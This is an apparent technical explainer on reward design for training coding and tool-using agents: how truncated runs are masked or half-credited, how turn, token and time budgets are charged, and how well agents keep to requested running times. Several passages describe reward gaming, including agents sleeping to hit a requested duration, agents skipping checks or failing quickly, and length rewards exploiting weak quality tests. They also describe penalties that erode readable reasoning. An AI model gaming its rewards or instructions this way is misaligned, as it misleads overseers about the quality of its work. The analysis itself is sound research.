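The right-hand side is the trainer's average update when it masks truncated runs for both networks. For each finished run, the trainer subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward and adjusts the run's probability accordingly. Training therefore maximises E[R | s, C], the expected reward given completion, which does not reward the agent for finishing.

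Under this goal, an agent that finished 2% of its runs with an average reward of 0.9 would score higher than one that finished all of them with an average of 0.8. In the earlier example of a careful and a quick policy, the careful one scores higher even at a cap of 30 turns, when 84% of its runs don't finish.

The derivation assumes an accurate critic and treats a whole run as one action. In practice, trainers assign credit token by token, and Zhou and colleagues note that the identity need not hold exactly in that case. The derivation also doesn't imply that truncation must rise. Masking removes the pressure to finish, and truncation then rises if the approaches that tend to overrun also score better when they finish.

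Zhou and colleagues tested this on open-ended programming problems with graded scores. Each run was a single long response of up to 32,768 tokens, so these weren't agents calling tools. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 problems, with 512 responses per batch, and gave the critic 30 steps of practice before the policy began to change. They compared three versions of the same training:

- Without masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly.
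- With masking for both the policy and the critic, the reward among finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low.
- With masking for the policy only, the overall reward was the highest of the three and truncation was lower.

A developer who plotted only the reward of finished runs would have judged the second version a success. In a repeat on competition mathematics with an 8,192-token limit, masking for both networks again led to more truncation and worse scores.

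### Masking only the policy update

The remedy is to let the critic learn from every run, including the truncated ones. Its prediction then becomes E[R | s], the average over all runs, which is lower than before if truncated runs score badly. A finished run looks better against this lower prediction, so finishing earns some credit by itself. Zhou and colleagues show that the average update becomes

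∇E[R | s, C] + (V_finished − V_all) × ∇log P(C)

where V_finished is the average reward of finished runs and V_all is the average over all runs. The second term pushes the agent to finish more often.

When only the policy is masked, the pressure to finish within the limit depends on how many runs the limit cuts off. If truncated runs score zero, then V_all = P(C) × V_finished, so the term in brackets equals (1 − P(C)) × V_finished. Without any masking, scoring truncated runs zero would make that term the full V_finished. Masking only the policy therefore gives 40% of the usual pressure when the limit cuts off 40% of runs, and 5% when it cuts off 5%. An agent that often overruns has a strong reason to finish sooner, but has little reason to rush once overruns are rare.

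This alone didn't make training stable. In the programming experiment, truncation rose sharply and the reward dropped near step 160. In the mathematics experiment, masking only the policy performed about as well as no masking at first, then collapsed. Zhou and colleagues ran the programming version three times, and two of the runs collapsed.

The full method also changes how the critic learns. It gives less weight to problems where rewards vary a lot, and it splits each batch into smaller updates so that an extreme result affects fewer responses. None of the three runs with the full method collapsed. Its best score on the programming benchmark was 14.8, compared with 13.9 for masking only the policy and 12.9 for ordinary PPO. On the mathematics benchmark, the full method reached 65.5 and ordinary PPO without any masking reached 64.1, while masking only the policy did worse than both, at 60.7.

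Most coding agents learn with a group baseline instead of a critic, but the same choice comes up when the trainer computes the group average. If the trainer leaves out truncated runs, the baseline estimates the reward of finished runs, and the argument about reward given completion should also apply here. If it counts them as zero, the baseline estimates the reward of all runs. In the table at the start of this section, counting them as zero raises the advantage of the two successful runs from +0.33 to +0.50.

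Geng and colleagues chose to keep truncated runs in the average. After their unmasked training collapsed, they continued to count each truncated run's reward in the baseline but removed its tokens from the update. Their reasoning is that a cut-off reveals nothing about whether the agent's earlier work was useful, while the reward still helps to show how well the group did. They trained on two simulation codes, one for plasma physics and one for ocean chemistry, with eight runs per task. The table compares the first and last five steps of training:

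| | Plasma, start | Plasma, end | Ocean, start | Ocean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs cut off by a limit | 39.5% | 6.6% | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Average reward, finished runs | 0.683 | 0.883 | 0.571 | 0.747 |
| Average reward, all runs | 0.427 | 0.828 | 0.381 | 0.597 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,103 | 1,135 | 780 | 914 |

Truncation fell here, as expected from the extra term. Turns grew slightly longer, so the agent wasn't finishing more often by writing less per turn. On the plasma code, a little over half of the gain in reward came from finishing more runs and the rest from better repairs. On the ocean chemistry code, most of the gain came from better repairs. On held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for plasma and from 0.286 to 0.571 for ocean chemistry.

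These tests are small, with 14 plasma tasks and 21 ocean tasks. The instructions gave the file, the line and the type of edit needed, so the agent only had to work out the correct code. Geng and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, which matters because Zhou and colleagues' runs often collapsed when repeated.

Song and colleagues describe the masking rule that failed for them as a reward of zero combined with a masked loss. If those zeros stayed in the group average, this was essentially the rule that worked for Geng and colleagues, and the two results conflict. With 20% of runs cut off, the rule would have supplied only about a fifth of the usual pressure to submit, perhaps too little for an agent already stuck in the habit of endless testing. This explanation is a guess, because the published comparison plots turns, reward and entropy but not the share of truncated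 runs.

### The same rule under a longer limit

Whether masking helps also depends on how tight the limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers mathematics and programming questions in a single response. The researchers trained it in stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage, they compared masking overlong responses with giving them a negative reward, starting from the same model in both cases.

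| Limit in training | Effect of masking compared with a penalty |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | Clear benefit |
| 16,000 tokens | Smaller benefit |
| 24,000 tokens | Almost no difference |
| 32,000 tokens | Worse results |

About 30% of responses exceeded the limit at the start of the 8,000-token stage. Many of them were probably sound reasoning that needed more room, so penalising them added a lot of noise to training. A response that is still unfinished after 32,000 tokens is more likely to be unproductive, and penalising it teaches the model to be concise.

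After the 32,000-token stage, the model trained with penalties scored 48.0% on a recent set of LiveCodeBench programming problems, compared with 45.1% for the model trained with masking. The gap was smaller on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, where they scored 71.4% and 70.2%. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of such averages on AIME at about 0.7 points, so the mathematics result is weak evidence that penalties work better.

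When both models could write up to 64,000 tokens in testing, the model trained with penalties still led the masked model by 48.7% to 45.7% on the programming problems, even though masking might have been expected to preserve the ability to use the extra room. Running out of tokens therefore doesn't fully explain the masked model's weaker score.

The 8,000-token stage also suggests that masking doesn't always make responses longer. The average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000 during that stage, apparently with masking on. Performance dropped at first, but the shorter reasoning helped once the limit rose. After the 16,000-token stage, models that had gone through the 8,000-token stage scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 51.8% for those that had skipped it.

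These responses involved no tools, so the token counts don't transfer to agents. The share of runs that hit the limit is probably a better guide. Geng and colleagues found that masking helped when over a third of runs were cut off, a share similar to that in the 8,000-token stage. However, a high share doesn't guarantee that masking will work. It didn't work for Song and colleagues, who had 20% of runs cut off.

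### Grading the unfinished work

If a truncated run may contain a correct answer, the trainer can simply check. Song and colleagues did this with forced submission. When an agent ran out of time, turns or tokens, the harness submitted the current state of the code on its behalf and the grader ran the usual tests. With r as the test result, either 0 or 1, the reward was:

- r, if the agent submitted by itself
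- 0.5 × r, if a limit ended the run

The 0.5 gives the agent a reason to submit. Suppose an agent has a patch with a 70% chance of being correct, and a further check would raise that to 90% (the numbers are invented). The limit might end the run during the check, leaving the patch as it was. If unsubmitted work gets no credit, the check raises the expected reward only when the chance of hitting the limit is below 22%. With half credit, that threshold rises to 36%. With full credit, the check is always worth trying, and the agent never has a reason to submit, because the harness will submit the patch when the run hits the limit.

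Even with half credit, training can discourage a correct but truncated run. In the leap-day group, run C earns 0.5 while the average is 0.63, so its advantage is slightly negative. The update discourages C because two other runs solved the same task in time. If the other three runs had all failed, the average would be 0.13 and C's advantage would be +0.38. If C had also scored zero in that case, all four rewards would be equal and the agent would learn nothing from the group. With half credit, the agent therefore learns to speed up on tasks it can often finish, but can still learn from slow successes on tasks it rarely solves.

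With this rule, Song and colleagues' training was stable, and the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8% after imitation to 61.4%. Each run could last up to 150 turns and 5,400 seconds. The harness also told the agent after every turn how many turns remained, so the agent's learning to finish can't be attributed to forced submission alone.

After training, the agent ran commands and edited code more often. Its runs also became longer, with the most common length between 120 and 140 turns. That looks like the opposite of rushing, although runs of that length come close to the cap. It isn't clear how much the extra work achieved, because the agent's success rate levelled off when the researchers allowed it more than about 125 turns.

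In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule to train a much smaller coding agent, with 4 billion parameters. A correct patch earned 0.5 if the run had reached its limit on context, tokens per turn, turns or time. Every failed run earned zero, whether or not it had finished. They used neither masking nor the usual penalty for overlong runs, and the agent eventually reached 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified. They also changed the training tasks as the agent improved, so that score is weak evidence of the value of half credit by itself.

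Kim and colleagues' early experiments suggest that the harness causes some truncation. In their first harness, the agent had to call a dedicated "finish" tool, and about 96% of the untrained model's runs reached the turn limit, often without submitting anything. They then built a simpler harness, in which any reply without a tool call ends the run. The untrained model's score rose from 8.3% to 37.2%, while a larger model scored 66.5% in both harnesses. The new harness also changed the other tools, so the ending rule may explain only part of the smaller model's gain. Song and colleagues' agent worked in a version of the first harness, so some of its failures to submit may have had the same cause.

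Grading unfinished work brings back Together AI's worry about accidental successes, because an agent that stumbles on a correct patch and then continues aimlessly until the cap still gets half a point. Forced submission also requires a grader that can judge an incomplete state. This is easy for a code patch, but a half-finished data migration or an unsent email may have no sensible partial result.

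### Penalising only some truncated runs

A trainer can also check why a run hit the limit. Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team (2026), in *AgentOmnia*, trained agents on office, business and consumer tasks and worried that masking every truncated run might push the agent towards longer responses. The team's trainer checks truncated runs for basic faults such as redundant or repeated tool calls. It gives runs with these faults a negative reward and discards the rest.

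Ordinary runs in that project earned 0 or 1, so a truncated run full of repeated calls ranks below a wrong answer. The penalty targets a habit the team found in failed runs, where the agent often repeated the same calls until the context was full when it should have asked the user for missing information. Run C would probably escape the penalty if the filter could distinguish a useful second test from a pointless one. A simple rule might not be able to, because an agent can have a good reason to run the same test before and after an edit.

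*AgentOmnia* raises a concern about the bias towards longer responses, but the evidence from other papers is mixed. Zhou and colleagues' truncation results support the concern, while the shrinking responses in Liu and colleagues' first stage are evidence against it.

Some runs stop for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the projects largely agree that these shouldn't count against it. Song and colleagues mask runs in which the sandbox fails to start or a server returns an error. *AgentOmnia* discards runs affected by failed services, broken environments or a grader that timed out. Geng and colleagues record infrastructure failures separately from graded results, so that a broken machine isn't recorded as a scientific error.

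Wall-clock timeouts are harder to classify, because a busy server can cause them. Song and colleagues' rule would give a correct patch from such a run half credit, as though the agent had been slow. Although masking loses some data, it is safer here because it doesn't teach the agent to make up for a slow machine.

The grader can also have a time limit. In training, Together AI scored a patch zero if its tests took longer than five minutes, compared with a limit of 30 minutes in the official benchmark. A correct patch in a project with a ten-minute test suite would count as a failure, even if the agent had worked quickly.

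### The options compared

| Option | Behaviour it encourages | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Score zero or below | Finishing within the limit, by working concisely or by cutting corners | Punishes correct work that the agent hasn't submitted; training collapsed for Geng and colleagues |
| Mask, and leave the run out of the critic or group average | Better finished runs, with no pressure to finish | Truncation approached 100% for Zhou and colleagues |
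| Mask, but keep the run in the critic or group average | Finishing more often, with less pressure as truncation falls | Later collapses for Zhou and colleagues; possibly the rule that failed for Song and colleagues |
| Force a submission and give full credit | Working until the cap, with no reason to submit | Rewards accidental successes and the aimless steps after them |
| Force a submission and give half credit | Longer work on hard tasks, with a reason left to submit | Runs drift towards the cap; slow successes can still lose out when the rest of the group succeeds |
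| Penalise only truncated runs with obvious faults | Avoiding loops and repeated calls | May mistake useful repeated checks for waste |
| Mask infrastructure failures | Nothing, since the agent didn't cause them | Slow machines can look like slow agents |

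## Rewards that charge for time, tokens and steps

A trainer can tell the agent its budget and lower the reward when it goes over, instead of stopping the run at the limit. A turn spent on a test that catches a bug then counts toward the penalty as much as a turn wasted on a typo.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared ten rewards for working within a budget. Nine let the agent overspend, and the tenth imposed an ordinary hard limit. All ten used the same training procedure, so the results are easier to compare than those of separate projects.

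### A budget the agent can see

Lamb and colleagues trained the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open model. Most of the experiments used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday digital chores by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. The others used BabyAI, a small grid world described in text. Each trained agent handled only one type of budget, which limited turns, generated tokens or API calls (requests to an app).

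The instructions give the total budget, and the harness reports how much is left after every turn. This extends Pardo and colleagues' time-awareness to other resources and to budgets that vary between runs.

The eight runs in each group shared a task and a budget picked at random from six, so each run's baseline came only from runs with the same budget. For the larger model on AppWorld, the budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 turns. Lamb and colleagues based these on how many turns an agent trained only to succeed had used. The lowest was at the 1st percentile, so nearly all of that agent's runs would have exceeded it. Runs could exceed their budget, up to a limit of 40 turns.

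The charge depends on the normalised cost c, which is the amount spent (C) divided by the budget (B):

c = C / B

A run that takes 30 turns on a budget of 20 has c = 1.5. The same formula works for turns, calls and tokens.

### Seven of the rewards

In the formulas below, R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The overrun x is c − 1 for a run that goes over budget and 0 otherwise. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

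| Name | Reward | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R for work done within the budget | A hard limit ends the run |
| Gate | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | The run may continue, but a late success earns nothing |
| Gate-Neg | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | Any overrun scores worse than a failure within budget |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | The agent pays from its first action |
| Linear-Mag | R − ½ min(1, x) | The charge starts at the budget and grows steadily |
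| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2x) | The charge starts at the budget, grows faster and approaches 1 |
| Dual | R − ½ min(1, x) − p if c > 1, otherwise R | Linear-Mag plus a price p for going over at all |

Linear-Mag is based on the penalty for long responses in DAPO, the method whose masking rule Together AI adapted. DAPO's penalty is zero up to a threshold length, then rises linearly to 1 at the maximum length. Lamb and colleagues set the threshold at the budget and the maximum at twice the budget. They also halved the penalty, because DAPO scores a failure −1 and a success +1, a range twice as wide as theirs.

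Dual adjusts its penalty p separately for each budget. The penalty starts at zero, rises when more than 5% of runs go over that budget and falls when fewer do. For the larger model, each update changes p by 0.06 × (share of runs over budget − 0.05). If 45% of runs kept going over, p would rise by 0.024 per update and reach its ceiling of 0.5 after about 21 updates.

The table below scores four invented runs on a budget of 20 turns:

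| Run | Gate | Gate-Neg | Linear-Cost | Linear-Mag | Sigmoid-Gate | Dual, highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 16 turns | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure in 16 turns | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success in 30 turns | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Failure in 30 turns | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.46 | −0.75 |

Trunc would score these runs the same way as Gate, as long as the late success still needed work at turn 20.

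If these runs formed a group, the average under Gate-Neg would be −0.25, and the 16-turn failure would have an advantage of +0.25. Training would make that failed run more likely because it stayed within budget. Under Gate, its advantage would be −0.25. Dual would give the 30-turn success a small positive advantage of about 0.13. Dual caps how heavily it penalizes extra turns, so a late success never scores below a failure within budget.

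### Which rewards worked best

Lamb and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded within its budget. At each budget, they compared the success rate under each reward with the best rate, then averaged the gaps across eight experiments. The experiments covered two model sizes, each with three kinds of budget on AppWorld and one on BabyAI.

| Reward | Average gap to the best, in percentage points | Budgets where it came within 2 points of the best |
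|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 6.5% |

Sigmoid-Gate had the highest success rate at 20.1% of budgets, more than any other reward. But the first four rewards are too close to rank confidently, because most comparisons used a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues retrained with Linear-Mag using other random seeds, its results differed by about ten points at medium budgets. Sigmoid-Gate varied by only a few points and generally stayed ahead of Linear-Mag at tight and medium budgets.

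Linear-Mag's penalty may be too small. A success that goes 10% over budget still earns a reward of 0.95, although it counts as a failure in the test. Sigmoid-Gate's penalty also starts at zero, but it grows about twice as fast at first and has a higher maximum.

All these agents needed training to use a budget well. Before training, the larger model succeeded within budget on only 37% of AppWorld runs with a 36-turn budget, and the smaller one on 19%, even though both could see how many turns remained. An agent trained only to succeed did better but still often went over budget. Agents trained with the better penalties for resource use used more turns and tokens on harder tasks and with larger budgets. They also kept much of their advantage on budgets and a personal-assistant benchmark that they hadn't trained on.

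Trunc's poor result is relevant to every trainer that cuts runs off. Under Gate, a run that exceeds its budget continues to its natural end and then scores zero. If another run in the group succeeded within budget, the update discourages what the slow run did, including its actions after the budget ran out. Trunc removes those later actions from the data, so the agent learns nothing from them. Trunc also makes every training run comply automatically, so compliance during training can't show whether the agent has learned to stop by itself.

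Lamb and colleagues trained with each reward for the same number of updates. Trunc needs fewer turns per update, so the gap might be smaller with equal computing time.

Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance, meaning that its agents most often finished within budget without a cut-off. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the −1 makes an agent hesitant near the limit, and the expected rewards are consistent with this. An agent that is almost out of turns scores 0 if it gives up. If it continues, it has some chance q of succeeding in time, and otherwise it exceeds the budget. Under Gate, continuing has an expected reward of q, so the agent should always try. Under Gate-Neg, the expected reward is q − (1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 50%, so an agent with a 40% chance of succeeding should quit.

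Dual uses a learned penalty, which is the same for every run that goes over budget, and a second penalty that grows with the size of the overrun. When every run in a group goes over budget, the first penalty cancels out of the comparison with the group average, but the second still separates slight overruns from large ones. A version with only the learned penalty had an average gap of 7.46 points. The cancellation doesn't fully explain this result, because Gate also gives no signal when every run goes over budget, yet it came second.

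### Charges that developers use

Lamb and colleagues trace Gate-Neg to the team behind Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. They say the team trained a separate expert model for each effort level, using a step penalty, and then combined the experts into one model. The developers' report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists reinforcement learning at several effort levels among the highlights of the model's training. Kimi (2026) launched the model with maximum effort as the default and planned to add low and high settings later. If the penalty for the low setting is as harsh as Gate-Neg's, it could make an agent give up on tasks that need only a few more turns.

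DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses a linear charge. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the instructions contain an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the trainer subtracts a charge that depends on it:

charge = min(C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L)

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C_max is the most the trainer will subtract. The rate k(b) starts at k₀ for the lowest effort level used in training and shrinks exponentially as effort rises, with the constant τ setting how quickly.

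With invented values of k₀ = 0.2, a lowest effort level of 25 and τ = 25, the penalty for a response of the reference length would be 0.2 at effort 25, 0.07 at 50, 0.03 at 75 and 0.01 at 100. At effort 25, a check that uses a tenth of the reference length would reduce the reward by 0.02, so the agent should skip it unless it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. At effort 100, a gain of 0.1 percentage points would be enough to justify the check.

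The trainer compares responses only with others at the same effort level, so a long response at effort 100 doesn't lose to a short one at effort 25. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 made outputs about 2.5 times as long and improved the scores:

| Benchmark | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
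| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

Levels between 60 and 80 reached most of the accuracy of level 100 with less than half the tokens. The last step up to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, with only a marginal improvement.

DeepSeek also penalizes time when it trains agents to work in teams. The trainer estimates how long the work should have taken, so that agents aren't penalized for a busy server. It converts token counts into time at fixed rates, adds the measured running time of tools, and totals these along the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. A test therefore adds to the penalty if everyone has to wait for the result, but may add nothing if a teammate runs it alongside other work.

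Designers must also decide whether to penalize failed runs for the resources they use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, applies a penalty on tool calls to every run in its knowledge-work training, but only to correct runs in tool use and search. If every run is penalized and all eight runs in a group fail, the one with the fewest tool calls scores highest, so training encourages the agent to fail quickly.

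If the penalty for calls applies only to correct runs, a group of failed runs doesn't push the agent to make fewer calls, and the average penalty for an extra call is small on hard tasks. For example, if the penalty is 0.01 per call, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time loses an average of only 0.002 for each extra call, while one that succeeds 90% of the time loses 0.009.

### Charges that start above a threshold

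Linear-Cost and DeepSeek's penalty apply from the first action or token, so a shorter success always scores higher until the penalty reaches its maximum. One-sided penalties apply only above a threshold, so the agent gains nothing by being briefer once it is below that threshold. Linear-Mag, Sigmoid-Gate, Dual and the penalty that Golubev and colleagues placed on turns are all one-sided.

Length targets for single responses vary in a similar way. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes two versions of L1, a method that trains a model to keep to a token budget. L1-Exact targets a specific number of tokens, while L1-Max only enforces a maximum.

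*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) combines a penalty for long reasoning with a test of quality. Its model predicts what a shopper will search for next, based on what they have viewed, saved and bought. For each input, the model writes several answers with short explanations. The trainer first checks whether each predicted search fits the evidence and would be useful. Only answers that pass can earn a higher reward for shorter reasoning, and the penalty applies only above a budget set for each input.

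Compared with training on quality alone, training with the full reward cut median reasoning length from 62 tokens to 14. Quality rose from 73.2% to 78.6%, and serious failures, such as an empty answer or one that named an unsupported product, fell from 3.6% to 1.6%. The reward had several parts, so the one-sided penalty may not account for most of the improvement. The task also needs only one short answer and no tools. Still, the drop to 14 tokens illustrates that a one-sided penalty protects only the work that fits under the threshold.

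The RecGPT team warns that a length reward built on a weak measure of quality will make the model exploit that measure more efficiently. For example, a coding agent's answer that passes the tests would qualify for the reward even if the agent had deleted a file that no test uses.

### What a charge does to careful work

An earlier example had a patch with a 70% chance of being correct, which a further check would raise to 90%. Suppose the check might push the run 10% over budget, and that the agent submits the patch afterwards either way. The check is worthwhile under these conditions:

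| Reward | The check pays when the chance of overspending is |
|---|---|
| Gate-Neg | below 11% |
| Gate | below 22% |
| Dual, highest price | below 36% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | anything |
| Linear-Mag | anything |

A check that certainly fits within the budget carries no penalty under any of the five, but it always carries one under Linear-Cost. With a budget of 20 turns, Linear-Cost subtracts 0.025 per turn, so a four-turn check has to raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points to increase the expected reward. The check in the example does that, but one that raises the chance from 95% to 99% doesn't.

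The leap-day group shows the same effect. With a budget of 60 turns, Gate gives a reward of 1 to both run A, which tested its fix, and run D, which submitted 20 turns sooner without testing. Linear-Cost gives A about 0.63 and D about 0.79, so training favours D.

Some careful work, such as backing up a file, may not raise the measured success rate. Under Gate, an agent with turns to spare has no reason either to keep the backup or to skip it. Under Linear-Cost, it has a reason to skip the backup no matter how much of the budget remains.

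This extra pressure doesn't seem to help much. Linear-Cost came no closer to the best success rate than Gate did, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that early pressure to finish doesn't necessarily help an agent succeed within its budget.

The resource that the trainer charges for also affects which kinds of care survive. In AppWorld, the three budgets worked like this:

| Budget | What is free | Careful work that costs extra |
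|---|---|---|
| Turns | Reasoning, and several calls in one block of code | Waiting to see a result before acting on it |
| API calls | Reasoning and plain code | Looking up documentation or reading data again |
| Tokens | Reading the apps' replies | Thinking a step through or writing a longer check |

Agents in these experiments received conflicting instructions. The general instructions told them to read an app's documentation before using it and to verify every part of the task before finishing. Agents with a budget for API calls were also told "don't make a call just in case", and each documentation lookup counted against that budget. The researchers didn't test the agents without this advice, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the rewards.

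These rewards did change how many API calls agents made per turn. Agents with a turn budget were told to put several calls into one block of code, because a block counts as one turn however many calls it contains. The agent trained only to succeed got the same advice but made about one call per turn. The Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual agents combined more calls when turns were scarce, making about 1.9 per turn on a budget of 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 on a budget of 32.

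Batching calls to save steps is sensible when the calls are independent, but the agent sees no output until the whole block has run. In one training run, an agent with two turns left wrote "I can batch multiple delete calls in one step" and did so in a single block. Lamb and colleagues present this as an example of good budgeting. If the first deletion had removed the wrong item, the agent could not have noticed before the next one ran.

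The researchers don't report how often their agents checked their work, how often they took harmful actions or whether their reasoning stayed readable. They found that agents that used more resources generally succeeded more often when the budget was ignored. Some of those extra resources presumably went to useful checking, but the figures don't separate checking from exploration or extra attempts.

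The evidence in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* is also indirect. DeepSeek says the effort level controls how much an agent explores and verifies across its turns, which would mean that users who choose low effort also get less checking. But it supports this with scores and output lengths, which would look much the same if the agent explored less but checked just as much.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how a small model asks an outside model for help. With a small penalty, the model increasingly made deeper and more expensive requests. With larger penalties, it kept a stronger preference for the shallowest requests. A similar penalty could affect how readily an agent asks a person for permission, if the trainer counts the question as a turn.

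Training that penalizes token use directly discourages models from writing out readable reasoning. Lamb and colleagues gave their larger model a budget of between 896 and 3,904 tokens for an entire run, including both its reasoning and its code. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a more extreme case. Its training model writes an explanation that people can inspect, but the smaller model that runs on phones keeps its intermediate steps in an internal numerical form and outputs only the predicted search. A wrong guess about someone's next purchase does little harm, but when an agent edits files or sends emails, a written explanation could be the only record of why it skipped a check.

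## How well agents estimate and control their running time

A language model has no clock, so an agent can't count seconds the way it can count the turns and tool calls in its transcript.

### Why a model has no clock

A model reads and writes tokens, which contain no information about how long they took to produce. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home graphics card. The model has no information about which of these it is running on, or in advance about how long a tool will take to reply.

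A language model can roughly estimate how long tasks take people, because its training text is full of that information. Garikaparthi asked several models to predict their own time on 68 short tasks. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, typically guessed about six times too long. In 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was the quicker one, it correctly picked the slower task only twice, so it was probably judging by how hard the tasks sounded. Guesses made after the work were also poor. The older GPT-4o guessed 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8.

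An agent has more evidence of how much time has passed, because its transcript includes output from tools. Test reports often end with a running time, file listings and logs carry dates, and many agents can run a command that prints the time. But a timestamp helps only if the agent uses it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents call a tool again when their information may be out of date. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a measure of how well its choices matched people's. Better models may improve on this. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that larger models, and models built for reasoning, judged more accurately how long conversations had lasted.

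### Working for as long as asked

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether current agents can work for a requested length of time. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program from scratch, and added an instruction to work for a set time, such as a full 20 minutes, and do as well as possible in that time. Each agent attempted each task three times, each with a different requested duration. The durations typically increased by a factor of four, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, so that one might be too short for the task and another too long. The longest request was 60 hours.

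The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits, so the agent decided when to stop. A hidden cut-off at twice the task's longest request ended 41 of about 2,000 runs. A timer outside the sandbox started when the agent received the task and stopped when its session ended. The agent could check the time, but it couldn't see or change the timer.

The tests covered three models, each in its developer's own harness: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested running time.

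| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical miss | Slope within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 0.90 |

A miss of 2× means that the run lasted either twice or half as long as requested. The slope s describes how far the running time follows the request:

running time ∝ requestˢ

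A slope of 1 means that doubling the requested time doubles the running time, and a slope of 0 means that the request has no effect. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Fable ran 1.9 times as long (16 to the power 0.24), Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times.

These slopes compare runs of the same task. Requests for longer runs mostly went to harder tasks, which take longer whatever the instruction, so pooling all the tasks raises Fable's slope to 0.59 and makes Fable look much more responsive than it is.

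Fable mostly took as long as the task needed rather than as long as requested. It overran 79% of the shortest requests, with a median running time of 1.8 times the request, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, with a median of 0.3 times the request. It matched the requested time better on open-ended work, where there is always more to improve. The slope of its running time against the requested time was 0.77 on five open-ended benchmarks and 0.16 on the other thirteen. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150.

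Most of Astra's misses were small overruns, usually on the shortest request. A 75-second request is hard to hit because it leaves less than four seconds of leeway, and a single turn can take longer than that.

Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped them on 34 of the tasks. These are the within-task slopes:

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
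| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Changing the harness moved the slope by about 0.15, while changing the model moved it by about 0.7. The swapped runs also went through a different online provider, but repeating some of Fable's original runs through that provider changed its slope by only 0.06.

In both harnesses, Fable tended to do most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, and then to measure elapsed time from that reading. On a chemistry question it was asked to answer in 75 seconds, it had a working clock throughout but thought for ten minutes before checking it "so I can pace this". It answered after 15 minutes.

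Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that control over running time comes from training environments that emphasise duration instructions, but they didn't test this.

### Being on time without working

An agent can meet a requested duration by waiting. The researchers read the transcripts of on-time runs, leaving out the question-and-answer tasks, to see what the agents were doing near the end. All four of Fable's runs were still making progress. Astra had 49 such runs:

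- In 11, it was still changing its result or running a job it needed.
- In 24, it was re-checking earlier work.
- In 14, it had put itself to sleep after appearing to finish.

Sol slept in 3 of its 13 runs. The researchers could classify 158 Astra runs, including the questions and the runs that missed their target. Of these, 14 (9%) were sleeping runs and 47% were re-checking runs.

When Astra had time left over, it checked its work far more often than it slept. A designer who wants careful work would hope for this, but the paper doesn't report how many mistakes the re-checking caught.

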